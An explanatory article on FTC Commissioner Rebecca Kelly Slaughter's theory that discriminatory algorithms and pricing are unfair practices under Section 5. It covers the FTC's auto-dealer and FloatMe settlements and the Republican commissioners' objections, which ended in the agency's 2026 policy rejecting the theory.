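# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter on algorithmic discrimination and the FTC's unfairness authority

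## The law and the cases behind the dispute

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter served on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, from 2018 until President Trump removed her in 2025. She argued that a company whose algorithms or data practices discriminate can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, even where no civil rights law covers the conduct. From 2022 to 2024, the FTC's Democratic majority brought four complaints that treated discrimination as an unfair practice. Republican commissioners objected that Section 5 is not an antidiscrimination law, and in August 2026 the FTC, by then entirely Republican, made that view its policy.

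Slaughter joined the Commission in one of its Democratic seats and was its acting chair for the first half of 2021, and President Biden later renominated her (Smith, *Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026). Trump fired her in March 2025 without alleging misconduct, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), and she sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3, holding that a president may remove FTC commissioners at will and overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected them (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

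### Section 5 and the unfairness test

The FTC, which Congress created in 1914, has five seats, and one party may hold no more than three. The commissioners vote on whether to take a company to court. To file a complaint, they need only a "reason to believe" that the company is breaking the law. Often the company has already agreed to settle, and the FTC files the complaint and a proposed order together. The order has the force of law once a judge signs it, but the judge does not have to decide whether the FTC read the statute correctly. All five cases described below ended in settlements.

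The 1914 Act dealt with unfair competition between businesses. In 1938 the Wheeler-Lea Act added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which protects consumers directly. Deception covers false or misleading claims, but a practice can be unfair even if the company has told no lies. Noah Phillips, a Republican commissioner, dissented in 2022 when the FTC first charged discrimination as an unfair practice. His two examples of unfairness were a firm that changes its customers' contracts without their consent and one whose poor security exposes their personal data. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, Phillips (2022) also points out that Section 5 gives the FTC no jurisdiction over banks, nonprofits or common carriers, among others.

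For decades the statute did not define "unfair". The FTC used the word increasingly broadly during the 1960s and 1970s, until Congress and the public pushed back. In the spring of 1980 a budget dispute briefly closed the agency. That December the Commission sent two senators a policy statement that limited what it would call unfair. In 1994 Congress wrote a three-part test into the law, at 15 U.S.C. § 45(n).

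The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, "substantial injury" to consumers. Consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid that injury, and it must be greater than any "countervailing benefits" that the practice brings to them or to competition. A firm's poor data security can meet all three. Customers lose money or time when thieves get hold of their records, they could not have inspected the firm's servers beforehand, and whatever the firm saved on security is unlikely to have benefited anyone enough to make up for the loss. The claim would fail if customers could easily have protected themselves, or if the practice had lowered prices enough to outweigh the harm.

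Under the 1994 amendment, the FTC may also consider established public policies as evidence, but they cannot be the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. The Commission therefore cannot call a discriminatory practice unfair simply because it violates a national policy against discrimination. It has to show the injury and meet the other two conditions. The test does not mention discrimination, protected classes (the groups, defined by traits such as race or sex, that antidiscrimination laws cover) or a company's intent.

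### What credit and consumer-reporting law cover

Two older statutes already apply to much of the data-driven decision-making that concerned Slaughter. One is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which forbids creditors to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction. It first covered sex and marital status, and Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance in 1976. The ban covers the price of a loan as well as the decision to grant it, so a lender that approves everyone but charges one group more can break the law. ECOA applies only to credit, so it does not govern what a shop charges a customer who pays cash, or which customers a subscription service turns away. Other federal statutes cover employment and housing, each with its own list of protected classes.

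The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), from 1970, regulates consumer reports, the files that credit bureaus and similar companies compile and sell for use in decisions such as those about credit, insurance and jobs. Bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to keep the reports accurate. Businesses may obtain reports only for permitted purposes, and must notify a person when a report contributed to a decision against them. FCRA contains no general ban on discrimination. A company can use an accurate report, give every required notice, and still score applicants by a formula that disadvantages one group. The Act also generally does not apply to what a business learns from its own dealings with its customers. An online retailer that sets individual prices from its own record of what people browse and buy is ordinarily outside both statutes.

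### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Antidiscrimination law has two theories of discrimination. Under the first, disparate treatment, someone intentionally treats people differently because of a protected trait. Phillips's example is an employer that will not consider women for a job. Courts can infer unstated intent when an employer's neutral-sounding explanation turns out to be a pretext.

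Disparate impact arises when a neutral policy burdens a protected class more than others without adequate justification, whether or not the harm was intended. For example, an employer's minimum height requirement applies to all applicants but excludes a larger share of women than men. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Under that Act, the plaintiff must first show that a policy causes a disparity. The defendant must then show that the policy serves a legitimate need. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

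Not every antidiscrimination statute permits claims of disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA does. Lower courts had accepted such claims under ECOA when the FTC brought the cases below. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024) wrote in *Joint Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* that every court to face the question had done so, and they cited Federal Reserve commentary that supported the same reading. Phillips, who opposed their use of Section 5, also knew of no court that had rejected such claims. The executive branch has since changed its reading. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, which made the Republican view official in 2026, cites an April 2026 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a June 2026 opinion from the Justice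 Department. Both conclude that ECOA bans only intentional discrimination.

### The five cases

Four of the five cases involved car dealers, and in all four the alleged discrimination involved interest-rate markups and add-ons sold with the car. Dealers often arrange the buyer's loan. A finance company quotes the rate at which it would take on the loan, and the dealer may add a markup and profit from the difference. On a five-year loan of $25,000, a markup from 5% to 7% costs the buyer about $1,400. Add-ons include service contracts, paint protection and insurance that pays off the loan if the car is wrecked.

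The first case was against Napleton, a dealership group based in Illinois. According to the FTC, its employees had "wide latitude" to raise the cost of a loan by increasing the interest rate or including add-ons in the contract, and Black customers paid more for both. The FTC and the state of Illinois alleged that the difference in cost violated ECOA. Khan and Slaughter wanted to add a count alleging that the discrimination was itself an unfair practice under Section 5. The Commission had only four members at the time and deadlocked on that count, so the complaint went ahead without it.

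By October 2022 the Commission had a fifth member and a Democratic majority. Its complaint against Passport Automotive Group contained the first unfair-discrimination count. Passport's policy was to add a standard markup of two percentage points. Employees could lower or waive it for a customer who had a competing offer or could afford only a certain monthly payment, but they had to write down the reason, and colleagues not involved in the sale had to check it. The FTC alleged that Passport did not follow these procedures, and that over three years Black and Latino customers paid more interest than similar white customers. It also alleged that they paid fees for inspection, preparation and the like more often and in larger amounts. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness*, a finance company had warned Passport of the problem, but Passport had not acted.

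Employees at Rhinelander, a Wisconsin dealer group, could add any markup up to the finance company's maximum, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC and Wisconsin AG enter into settlements with auto dealerships* (2023). The FTC and the state alleged that American Indian customers paid larger markups, and more for add-ons, than white customers. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *FTC and Wisconsin Take Action Against Rhinelander Auto Center* (2023) adds that the gap in markups had widened since new owners took over in 2019. The dealer group settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to Hudson Cook's *FTC fines Wisconsin area auto group*.

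FloatMe, the only defendant that did not sell cars, ran an app that offered small cash advances for a monthly fee. The FTC alleged that it ignored income from public assistance when deciding who could have an advance, and that it turned down people who lived on Social Security, military or unemployment benefits while still charging them the fee. The case is much closer to disparate treatment than the dealer cases are, because ECOA prohibits discrimination based on receipt of public assistance and the company allegedly refused people for that reason. The FTC therefore did not need to compare averages between groups.

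The last case was against Coulter, a dealership group in Arizona. The FTC and the state alleged that it arranged loans with higher markups and costlier add-ons for Latino customers. Khan and colleagues described the differences as statistically significant even after accounting for other factors. Auto Remarketing's *FTC reviews 3 dealer group settlements after abandoning disparate impact* reports that Coulter paid $2.6 million and that in 2026 the FTC relaxed some of the terms it had imposed in the Napleton, Passport and Coulter cases. All the commissioners voted for the action against Coulter (Auto Remarketing, *Dissension surfaces even when FTC votes unanimously to punish Arizona dealers*), but the two Republicans dissented from the unfair-discrimination count.

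| Case and filing date | Alleged discrimination | Average disparity | Payment | Commission vote | Unfair-discrimination count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napleton, March 2022 | Higher loan and add-on costs for Black buyers | $190 more interest; $99 more for add-ons | $10 million | 4–0 | No; members deadlocked | FTC |
| Passport, October 2022 | Higher loan costs and fees for Black and Latino buyers | $291 more interest for Black buyers; $235 more for Latino buyers | $3.38 million | 4–1; Phillips dissented, and Christine Wilson dissented in part | Yes, the first | Phillips; Kelley Drye |
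| Rhinelander, October 2023 | Higher loan and add-on costs for American Indian buyers | $401 more from markups; $1,362 more for add-ons | $1.1 million | 3–0 | Yes | Wisconsin Department of Justice |
| FloatMe, January 2024 | Refusal of cash advances to people on public assistance | None given; outright refusal | $3 million | 3–0 | Yes | FTC |
| Coulter, August 2024 | Higher loan and add-on costs for Latino buyers | Nearly $1,200 more for interest and add-ons together | $2.6 million | Unanimous on the action; two dissents on this count | Yes | Khan and colleagues; Auto Remarketing |

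The disparities are the FTC's allegations, and no court tested them. They are averages, so they do not show how much more any one buyer paid because of race. On the $25,000 loan above, Passport's $291 gap would come to about four-tenths of a percentage point. The settlement payments do not measure the harm from discrimination alone, since every settlement also covered charges of deceiving customers or billing them without their consent. In the Napleton case, 83% of the buyers in one survey had paid for add-ons they had not authorized or that the dealer had misrepresented. The figure for Coulter was 92%.

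The FTC also needed a way to tell who belonged to which group. Lenders other than mortgage lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race. Without such records, investigators commonly estimate race from a person's surname and address, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The FTC now objects to the method, citing criticism of its high error rates for racial minorities. Such errors can hide a real gap between groups or make one appear where none exists.

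The 3–0 votes in Rhinelander and FloatMe do not show bipartisan support, because the three Democrats were the only commissioners at the time. No Republican commissioner ever supported an unfair-discrimination count, though Republicans did vote for ECOA charges over the same kind of conduct. Phillips wrote that he would have supported the Passport complaint without the Section 5 count.

None of these cases tested the theory on a discriminatory algorithm. In Napleton, Passport and Rhinelander, the FTC traced the disparities to employees' discretion over prices, and the settlements reduced that discretion. Passport had to charge every customer the same markup or none, while Napleton and Rhinelander had to accept caps. In Coulter, the majority described the same kinds of markups and add-on charges and mentioned no automated pricing. FloatMe told customers that an algorithm could raise their limits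 over time, but the FTC alleged that no such algorithm existed and that staff made the few increases by hand, and one supervisor called the claim "a lie" in an email. In announcing that case, the FTC did not specify whether software or staff had turned away the people on public assistance.

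## Slaughter's case for treating discrimination as unfair

Slaughter made the argument nearly three years before the FTC first charged a company with unfair discrimination. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, a January 2020 speech at the UCLA School of Law, she warned that flawed algorithms were keeping people from jobs, loans, homes and medical care, and proposed that the FTC use its unfairness authority against such algorithms (Slaughter, 2020). In August 2021 she and two members of her staff, Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal, expanded the speech into a Yale journal article with the same title. They took a firmer position on intent in the article, writing that when a neutral-looking variable stands in for a protected trait and produces a disparate impact, it "can and should give rise to legal liability even if it is not intentional" (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021).

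### How algorithms hide and amplify bias

Slaughter worried that algorithms make old kinds of discrimination more widespread and harder to see, though she did not think they had created new kinds. One model may score millions of people, so a single bad assumption affects all of them. Outsiders usually cannot tell which inputs led to a decision, and people tend to assume computers are neutral.

Sometimes the problem is the data. Amazon tried to build a hiring tool from résumés it had received, most of which came from men. The tool kept favoring men despite the engineers' efforts to correct it, and Amazon dropped it before using it. When the pandemic forced the International Baccalaureate to cancel its exams, it estimated students' scores partly from their schools' past results. That probably hurt strong students at weak schools, and some reportedly lost scholarships. Although a school's past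 results are not a protected trait, the case shows how old inequalities get into a model.

Other systems draw conclusions that no data could support. Some companies sell software that they say can read emotions or character from a face or voice. One hiring product claimed to score applicants on more than sixty traits, including "adventurous" and "cultured", from a 30-second video. Yet a review of more than a thousand studies found that facial movements alone are a poor guide to what people feel. Slaughter noted that such products may also give lower scores to applicants with disabilities, whose expressions or speech can differ from those of most employees.

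Companies could catch many of these problems by testing. One widely used medical algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. White patients spend more on care than equally sick Black patients, so the algorithm rated white patients as needier. Researchers estimated that this cut the number of Black patients chosen by more than half. They found the flaw by comparing the scores with how sick the patients were, which the manufacturer could have done years earlier. The manufacturer then worked with them to reduce the bias by 84%.

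A company that does not record a trait cannot run such a test. LinkedIn's search engine suggested "Stephan Williams" to people who typed "Stephanie Williams", but a reporter who tried the 100 most common male names never got a woman's name. LinkedIn denied any bias at first. An executive later conceded that the engineers had left gender out of the system and so could not check whether the results favored men.

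Leaving out a trait does not prevent proxy discrimination either. The US housing department alleged that Facebook chose who saw housing ads partly by users' "likes", locations and purchases, and that the resulting groups matched protected classes. In a separate experiment, researchers requested the same audience for three job ads. The lumber job ad went to an audience that was 90% male, the supermarket cashier ad to one that was 85% female, and the taxi driver ad to one that was 75% Black.

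Slaughter also cited evidence in algorithms' favor. In one study of mortgages, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than others for home-purchase loans from face-to-face lenders. The gap was 5.3 basis points when algorithms set the terms, which suggests that an algorithm can discriminate and still be fairer than the people it replaced.

### Why existing law seemed insufficient

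Slaughter and colleagues considered civil rights laws the natural place to start. Those laws already ban discrimination in employment, housing, credit and health care, and using an algorithm does not exempt a company from them. But not every agency can enforce them. The housing department could accuse Facebook of discrimination because the department enforces housing law. The FTC had little explicit authority over discrimination, although Slaughter thought it arguably had the most direct jurisdiction over companies' use of AI on consumers.

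Proof was another difficulty. In the speech, Slaughter said that opaque systems make discriminatory intent harder to establish. In the article, she and her coauthors dropped the reference to intent and said that opacity makes discrimination itself harder to demonstrate. That is true but a weak reason to prefer Section 5, because disparate impact claims under ECOA already avoided the question of intent, and the FTC would need much the same data to show a disparity under either law. The agency most needs access to companies' records, and it has an advantage there because Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file reports on their business practices.

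Under ECOA and FCRA, a lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse-action notice. If a consumer report contributed to the decision, the notice explains how to see the file and dispute errors. The notice covers only that person's result, so a Black applicant cannot learn from it whether the lender approved white applicants with similar finances. Slaughter and colleagues suggested that companies report how often they issue such notices and how many errors people find. Those totals would not show any racial pattern unless someone had also recorded the applicants' race.

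Outside the mortgage business, most lenders do not record an applicant's race or sex, because the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally stops them from asking. The hope was that lenders who did not know these traits would not discriminate. Slaughter thought that experience had disproved this, often because other information served as a proxy for them.

The regulation makes an exception for lenders that collect the data to test their own compliance, and Slaughter wanted the FTC to encourage them to use it. Very few lenders did, and she and her coauthors guessed that the rest feared creating evidence against themselves. They proposed that enforcers treat testing, and fixing what the tests reveal, as a strong sign of good faith, and treat a failure to test as indifference. Slaughter had also suggested in the speech using the data to train fairer models, but she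 kept only the testing in the article, which is closer to what the exception allows.

This proposal required no new law or new reading of Section 5, and it would have given lenders better data than estimates of race from surnames and addresses. But lenders had little incentive to adopt it, because Slaughter offered them goodwill but no promise of immunity, and a lender that found a disparity could no longer say it had not known.

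### What Slaughter thought Section 5 could do

Unfairness takes up only a few paragraphs in each work. In the article, Slaughter and colleagues first discussed other uses of Section 5, including algorithmic disgorgement (making a company delete models built on unlawfully obtained data) and deception charges against companies that oversell their software. They then gave examples of algorithmic practices that might be unfair, such as secretly recording people to feed a model or using an algorithm to exclude someone from an opportunity because of "actual or perceived status in a protected class".

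Excluding people because of their status sounds like disparate treatment, but most of Slaughter's examples were disparities that nobody seems to have intended. She did not work through how the unfairness test would apply to them. In both works she called unfairness "an imperfect tool". It can be hard to say what injury a disparity has caused, and the test's other two conditions add to the difficulty.

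The article adds that the FTC could nonetheless use the tool against "the fundamentally unfair phenomenon of unlawful discrimination". The word "unlawful", which Slaughter had not used at this point in the speech, makes the claim ambiguous. If it means discrimination that already violates another statute, the FTC could use Section 5 to enforce existing bans but not to prohibit anything new. A retailer could then keep charging prices that burdened one group if no civil rights law covered those prices.

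The rest of the passage suggests a broader meaning. Slaughter and colleagues wrote of conduct that harms consumers because of their protected status, and did not require that it also violate another law. They may have meant discrimination that Section 5 itself makes unlawful, but then they assumed what they needed to prove. Khan and Slaughter were clearer in their 2022 statement on Napleton. According to Dealership Guy's *FTC modifies agreements with auto dealer groups after ditching disparate impact*, they wanted the Commission to evaluate "any discrimination" of the relevant kinds under its unfairness authority. That wording does not require a breach of another law.

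### Rules and legislation

Slaughter also wanted the FTC to write rules, since enforcement cases come only after the harm has occurred. Section 18 of the FTC Act allows this, through a slow procedure that includes an extra round of public comment and hearings on disputed facts. A rule might require companies to explain and audit their automated decisions. But Slaughter and colleagues acknowledged that the FTC cannot use a rule to ban conduct it could not already challenge under the Act. A rule therefore cannot extend Section 5 to discrimination if that section does not already cover it.

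In August 2022, the Commission voted 3–2 to take the first step toward a rule. Its notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), invited comments on how companies collect and use personal data. It contained 95 questions in 11 subject areas, according to Nextgov's *FTC Considering New Data Privacy Regulations* (2022). Slaughter said that the Commission should not wait for Congress, which was then debating a privacy bill. She said that individual cases had not deterred companies and that asking for consent had not protected users. Those reasons applied to data practices in general, not specifically to discrimination.

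Because the notice was so broad, Hutnik, VanDruff and Burstein (2022) thought in *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking* that it was unlikely to produce a rule soon. Under the policy it adopted in 2026, the FTC does not regard discrimination as an unfair practice, so it has little room to issue a rule based on Slaughter's theory.

Slaughter wanted new legislation as well as enforcement under Section 5. She pointed to the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies assess their automated systems for bias and correct what they found. She also wanted civil rights provisions in a federal privacy law, and wrote that "there is no substitute for strong civil rights laws". Under her reading of Section 5, the FTC has to meet the unfairness test in every case, whereas a new statute could list the protected classes and ban discrimination directly.

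### The gap-filler argument

Rohit Chopra, another Democratic commissioner, was more direct about extending Section 5 beyond existing civil rights law. In 2020 the FTC accused a car dealer, Liberty Chevrolet, of violating ECOA by charging Black and Latino buyers higher markups. Chopra wrote that the conduct was also unfair. He added that the Commission could use unfairness and disparate impact analysis against "harmful discrimination in other sectors of the economy", as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC settles action against D.C. area auto dealer group over illegal fees* (2022) reports.

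Mayer Brown's *US FTC Announces Landmark “Unfair” Discrimination Case Against Auto Dealer* (2022) credits Chopra with the first statement of the theory. Slaughter's speech came slightly earlier, but her remark about exclusion was brief and did not mention disparate impact. In a 2021 paper, Hayes and Schellenberg made the related argument that the ban on unfair practices can fill the gaps between discrimination laws, which Congress has passed for one field at a time. According to Kelley Drye, Phillips later used "gap filler" as a criticism because he thought Congress should fill those gaps.

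The theory could fill two gaps. The first is where a law already bans the discrimination but the FTC cannot enforce it, as with housing. The second is where no other law bans it. Slaughter's complaint about agencies without civil rights powers concerns the first gap, while Chopra's phrase "other sectors" can include both. Filling the second gap requires a much larger claim, that Section 5 bans discrimination where no other law does.

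### The test in Napleton, Passport and Coulter

Slaughter first applied the test to a company in Napleton, where she and Khan addressed each condition in a joint statement. The injury was financial, since Black customers had paid more for loans and add-ons. Overcharges are a common consumer injury, so the injury condition was the easiest to meet.

They also considered the injury unavoidable, because the customers could not change their race or influence how the dealer set its prices. Car buyers can haggle or find another loan, but the majority in Passport said that customers "typically had no way of knowing" that they were paying more than white customers, and a buyer who does not suspect an overcharge has no reason to shop around. This is a better argument than the customers' inability to change their race, which by itself would make every injury to a racial group unavoidable, even one that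 the company had clearly disclosed.

The remaining condition concerns whether benefits offset the injury. If Black customers paid more, then other customers paid less, and lower prices ordinarily benefit consumers. Khan and Slaughter did not accept those lower prices as an offsetting benefit. There is good reason for that position, since otherwise a company could justify overcharging one group by giving another a discount. The position is most persuasive when markups have nothing to do with customers' creditworthiness, as the FTC alleged in Passport, and less persuasive when a price difference reflects costs or makes a product affordable to more people.

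The Passport majority, which now included Bedoya, called its count a "straightforward application of Section 5" and found no countervailing benefits in the company's pricing. The case also came close to testing the gap-filler argument. The FTC alleged that Passport charged Latino customers at least one extra fee 42% more often than white customers. Mayer Brown points out that the agency did not specifically allege that these fees were part of the loan. If they were not, ECOA may not have covered them, in which case only the Section 5 count would have reached them.

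In Coulter, Khan and colleagues added that the same conduct can violate both ECOA and Section 5, and that enforcers routinely charge separate violations from one set of facts. They promised to judge each case individually instead of assuming that discrimination is exempt from the unfairness test. This explains why the FTC may bring both charges when both laws apply, but it doesn't settle whether Section 5 applies when ECOA does not.

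### An example outside credit

All the FTC's unfair-discrimination cases involved some form of credit, but a footnote in the article describes an example that did not. The Princeton Review sold SAT preparation at prices that varied by ZIP code. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, found that Asians were nearly twice as likely as non-Asians to get a higher price. Slaughter and colleagues offered this as a possible example of discriminatory pricing but did not apply the unfairness test to it, and the FTC brought no case against the company.

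ECOA would probably not apply, because a family paying for a course is buying a service, not borrowing money. If the company offered installments, ECOA would govern the terms of that credit, but a family paying in full would still face the ZIP-code price. FCRA would not help either, because a ZIP code that a customer gives to a seller is not a consumer report. Another federal statute, 42 U.S.C. § 1981, forbids racial discrimination in contracts only if it is intentional, and ProPublica's figures show a disparity but not intent.

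Under Section 5, the FTC would first need to identify an injury. Suppose a course costs $200 more in one ZIP code than in another. Across thousands of families, the extra cost could be substantial. But everyone in the expensive area pays it, so an Asian family gets the same price as the white family next door. In the dealer cases, the FTC alleged that minority customers paid more than similar white customers. Here, since a high price is not unfair in itself, the FTC would have to argue that the injury is the heavier burden on Asian families as a group.

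Whether families could avoid the injury is debatable. The reasoning from Passport helps the FTC, because customers may not know that others pay less. The company could reply that each family saw the price before paying and could have chosen another course. This reply is stronger than a car dealer's would be, because the dealer's markup is hidden inside the interest rate.

The company could also point to benefits. Families in cheaper areas might pay less than they would under a single national price, and some of the difference might reflect local costs. The article also describes how the job-matching company ZipRecruiter replaced a flat $99 fee in 2015 with prices based on customers' survey answers. Its profits rose 84%, yet most customers paid less than before. If the Princeton Review's pricing had a similar effect, it might be lawful if the FTC counted those savings. Under the approach that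 Khan and Slaughter took in Napleton, the FTC would leave them out, and the pricing could well be unfair.

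## The Republican commissioners' case against it

Republican commissioners objected to the FTC declaring a price unfair when no civil rights law forbids it, as might happen in the Princeton Review example. Phillips made the fullest case in his October 2022 dissent in Passport. Christine Wilson, the other Republican at the time, agreed with him on the merits. According to Kelley Drye, she spent most of her own statement arguing that the FTC had too little evidence to charge Passport's president and vice president personally.

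By the time of Coulter in 2024, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak held the Republican seats. Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) adopted Phillips's reasons and added an argument from history. Holyoak's longer *Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) replied directly to the majority. Both commissioners supported the ECOA charge but doubted that ECOA covers unintentional disparities.

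### The wording of Section 5

Section 5 does not use the word "discriminate" or "discrimination", unlike the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Equal Pay Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Congress could have added the word in 1938, when it banned unfair practices, or in 1994, when it wrote the unfairness test after passing many civil rights laws. Phillips concluded that Congress had not meant to cover discrimination on either occasion.

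Civil rights laws also specify whom they protect and in what settings. Title VII of the 1964 Act applies to employment and lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin, while the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. Ferguson added that these laws set out when a company may treat people differently. For example, Title VII exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers, and ECOA lets lenders consider age in some statistically justified ways. Section 5 has no such lists or exceptions. Under the majority's theory, Phillips wrote, the FTC could even object to disparities based on "qualification or customer loyalty".

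The absence of the word "discrimination" from Section 5 is weak evidence, because the section does not mention data security either, and Phillips accepted that the FTC can police that. The lack of a list of protected classes is a more serious problem, because somebody has to decide which disparities count, and the existing laws differ. ECOA protects people who receive public assistance but Title VII does not, and the Fair Housing Act protects families with children but ECOA does not. If the FTC combined all the lists, it would apply rules that Congress wrote for landlords to shops and apps.

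The majority could have answered that unfairness does not depend on protected classes, since a hidden overcharge harms whoever pays it, but it did not claim that every price difference between similar customers is unfair. Businesses often charge such customers different prices, if only because some people haggle harder. The dealer cases stood out because the differences followed race or ethnicity, traits the unfairness test does not single out. Khan and colleagues did not say in Coulter which classes Section 5 protects, and they could avoid the question because ECOA already covered every trait in the FTC's cases.

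Phillips gave two examples of lawful conduct that he thought the theory could make illegal. A dating service might let users filter potential partners by race or religion, so that members of some groups get fewer matches. A music service's algorithm might recommend male artists more often than female ones. He admitted that a federal case over Spotify recommending Ed Sheeran more often than Taylor Swift sounded silly, but said the majority's reading allowed such a case.

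The FTC would struggle to win either case. It would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and under its own 1980 policy statement, emotional harm alone ordinarily does not qualify. Musicians who lose listeners are the service's suppliers, not its consumers. People who use a dating service also benefit from choosing whom to meet. Phillips was right that the theory is not limited by sector or protected class, but he overlooked how much the rest of the unfairness test would exclude.

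Phillips also argued that Section 5 could not cover disparate impact even if it covered discrimination. The Supreme Court reads an antidiscrimination law to include disparate impact when the text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. He thought Section 5 failed this standard. This is his least persuasive textual argument. The unfairness test concerns whether a practice causes injury, so if Section 5 covers discrimination at all, the company's intent should make little difference.

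For the same reason, the objection to the statute's wording excludes intentional discrimination as well as disparate impact. Suppose a shop secretly charges Latino customers more for goods they buy with cash. The customers lose money and cannot detect the overcharge, and it is hard to see any benefit that would outweigh the harm. The conduct seems to meet all three conditions of the unfairness test. But if Section 5 does not cover discrimination, the FTC cannot bring a discrimination case against the shop, and the customers have to rely on other laws, such as § 1981. None of the three dissents discussed such a case, but the FTC's 2026 policy rules out all antidiscrimination claims under Section 5.

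### Gaps that Congress left

Chopra had wanted to use Section 5 to fill the gaps between civil rights laws. Phillips replied that the gaps "are in fact lines drawn by the legislature". Congress had banned discrimination only on some grounds and in some parts of the economy, and some of its laws covered only intentional discrimination. In his view, an agency that fills those gaps in the name of public policy replaces the policy Congress adopted. On this argument, the Princeton Review's prices were lawful because Congress had chosen not to forbid unintentional racial disparities in the price of a course.

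Ferguson objected that the theory implied that Congress had passed "the broadest antidiscrimination law in American history in 1938" and that the FTC had not noticed until 2022. If Congress had done so, he could not see why so many Americans had struggled for the civil rights laws that followed. He pointed to decisions, including *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court was suspicious of agencies that claimed to find sweeping new power in old statutes. Holyoak added that since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The FTC would have to persuade a judge that Congress had made it "a civil rights enforcer across the entire economy".

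The history is good evidence that nobody in 1938 expected Section 5 to be used this way. The later civil rights laws are weaker evidence against this use. Many of those laws let victims sue, which Section 5 does not, and they apply to banks, nonprofits and other organizations outside the FTC's jurisdiction. Congress therefore had reason to pass them even if Section 5 already covered some of the same conduct. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument from the hotel company Wyndham, which said Congress would not have written data security laws for particular industries if Section 5 already covered data security.

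Phillips may also have overstated how deliberate Congress's choices were. The legislators who wrote ECOA in 1974 could not have considered an online retailer that sets prices from browsing records, so the gap in coverage may be accidental. But an oversight by Congress does not give the FTC authority it otherwise lacks, and Khan and colleagues did not respond to the historical argument in Coulter.

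### Whether the FTC judged a policy or a disparity

Phillips also thought the majority had misapplied the unfairness test. The FTC ordinarily identifies something a company did and then weighs the harm against the benefits, and a disparate impact claim likewise starts with a policy. In the Passport count, which Mayer Brown quotes, the FTC alleged that the defendants "impose higher costs on Black and Latino consumers" than on similar white consumers, which describes an effect rather than a policy. Phillips argued that the majority had treated the disparity as both the conduct and the injury, and then considered only the disparity when it weighed costs and benefits.

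Holyoak made the same criticism in Coulter. She wrote that the law requires the FTC to assess an act or practice, which in this case was in effect a neutral policy, and that the majority had not assessed it.

The outcome of a case can depend on whether the FTC judges the policy of flexible markups or only the disparity in discounts. Suppose a dealer's flexible markups save its customers $300,000 a year in discounts, but Latino customers receive $100,000 less than they would if the dealer treated them like similar white customers. If the FTC judges the policy, it has to weigh the $300,000 benefit against the $100,000 harm, and the policy may pass. If it judges only the disparity, it has no benefit to weigh against the $100,000 harm.

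In Passport, the FTC could have met this objection by naming the company's alleged failure to follow its own discount procedures as the unfair practice. Passport could have followed the procedures and still offered discounts, so the failure had little benefit beyond saving some paperwork. A case about an algorithm would be harder if the company had followed its procedures and the formula that produced the disparity also lowered costs for most customers.

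Khan and colleagues replied that Holyoak had not identified any flaw in their analysis. They asked whether she believed that Latino customers had not been substantially injured, that they could have avoided the injury, or that the benefits of charging them more than similar white customers outweighed it. The challenge was partly fair, because Holyoak had not disputed the injury or claimed that customers could have avoided it. But the last question considered only the benefits of charging Latino customers more, which was the approach Phillips had complained of. He and Holyoak wanted the majority to consider the benefits of the dealer's pricing policy.

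Holyoak replied that reciting the words of the test was not enough, and that the majority had avoided the prior question of whether Congress gave the FTC this power. She compared its approach to the FTC's 2024 ban on noncompete agreements, which a court had blocked after finding that the agency read too much into its power to "make rules". The unfairness statute gives her some support, because it bars the FTC from calling a practice unfair "unless" it meets the three conditions. That makes them necessary but does not make them sufficient. Phillips had been less careful, writing that a practice is unfair if it meets the test, which is closer to the majority's view.

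### Comparing the unfairness test with the housing test

Phillips compared the majority's theory with the three-step test for disparate impact in housing. A landlord might accept only tenants who earn at least three times the rent, which excludes a larger share of Black applicants but helps ensure tenants can pay. A rejected applicant can win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative, perhaps accepting a record of on-time payments, would meet the same need. If the applicant cannot identify one, the landlord wins no matter how large the disparity is.

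Under the unfairness test, the FTC would compare the harm to rejected applicants with benefits such as fewer unpaid bills and lower rents for other tenants. If it thought the harm was greater, it could condemn the requirement even though the landlord needed it and had no alternative. Phillips concluded that the FTC could punish conduct that antidiscrimination laws cover but permit.

He did not mention that unfairness is harder to prove in other respects. The FTC has to show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, which housing law does not require. It also has to show that benefits do not outweigh the injury, while in a housing case the defendant has to justify the policy. And a simple comparison of harms and benefits could excuse a company that ignored a less discriminatory alternative, if the benefits still outweighed the harm.

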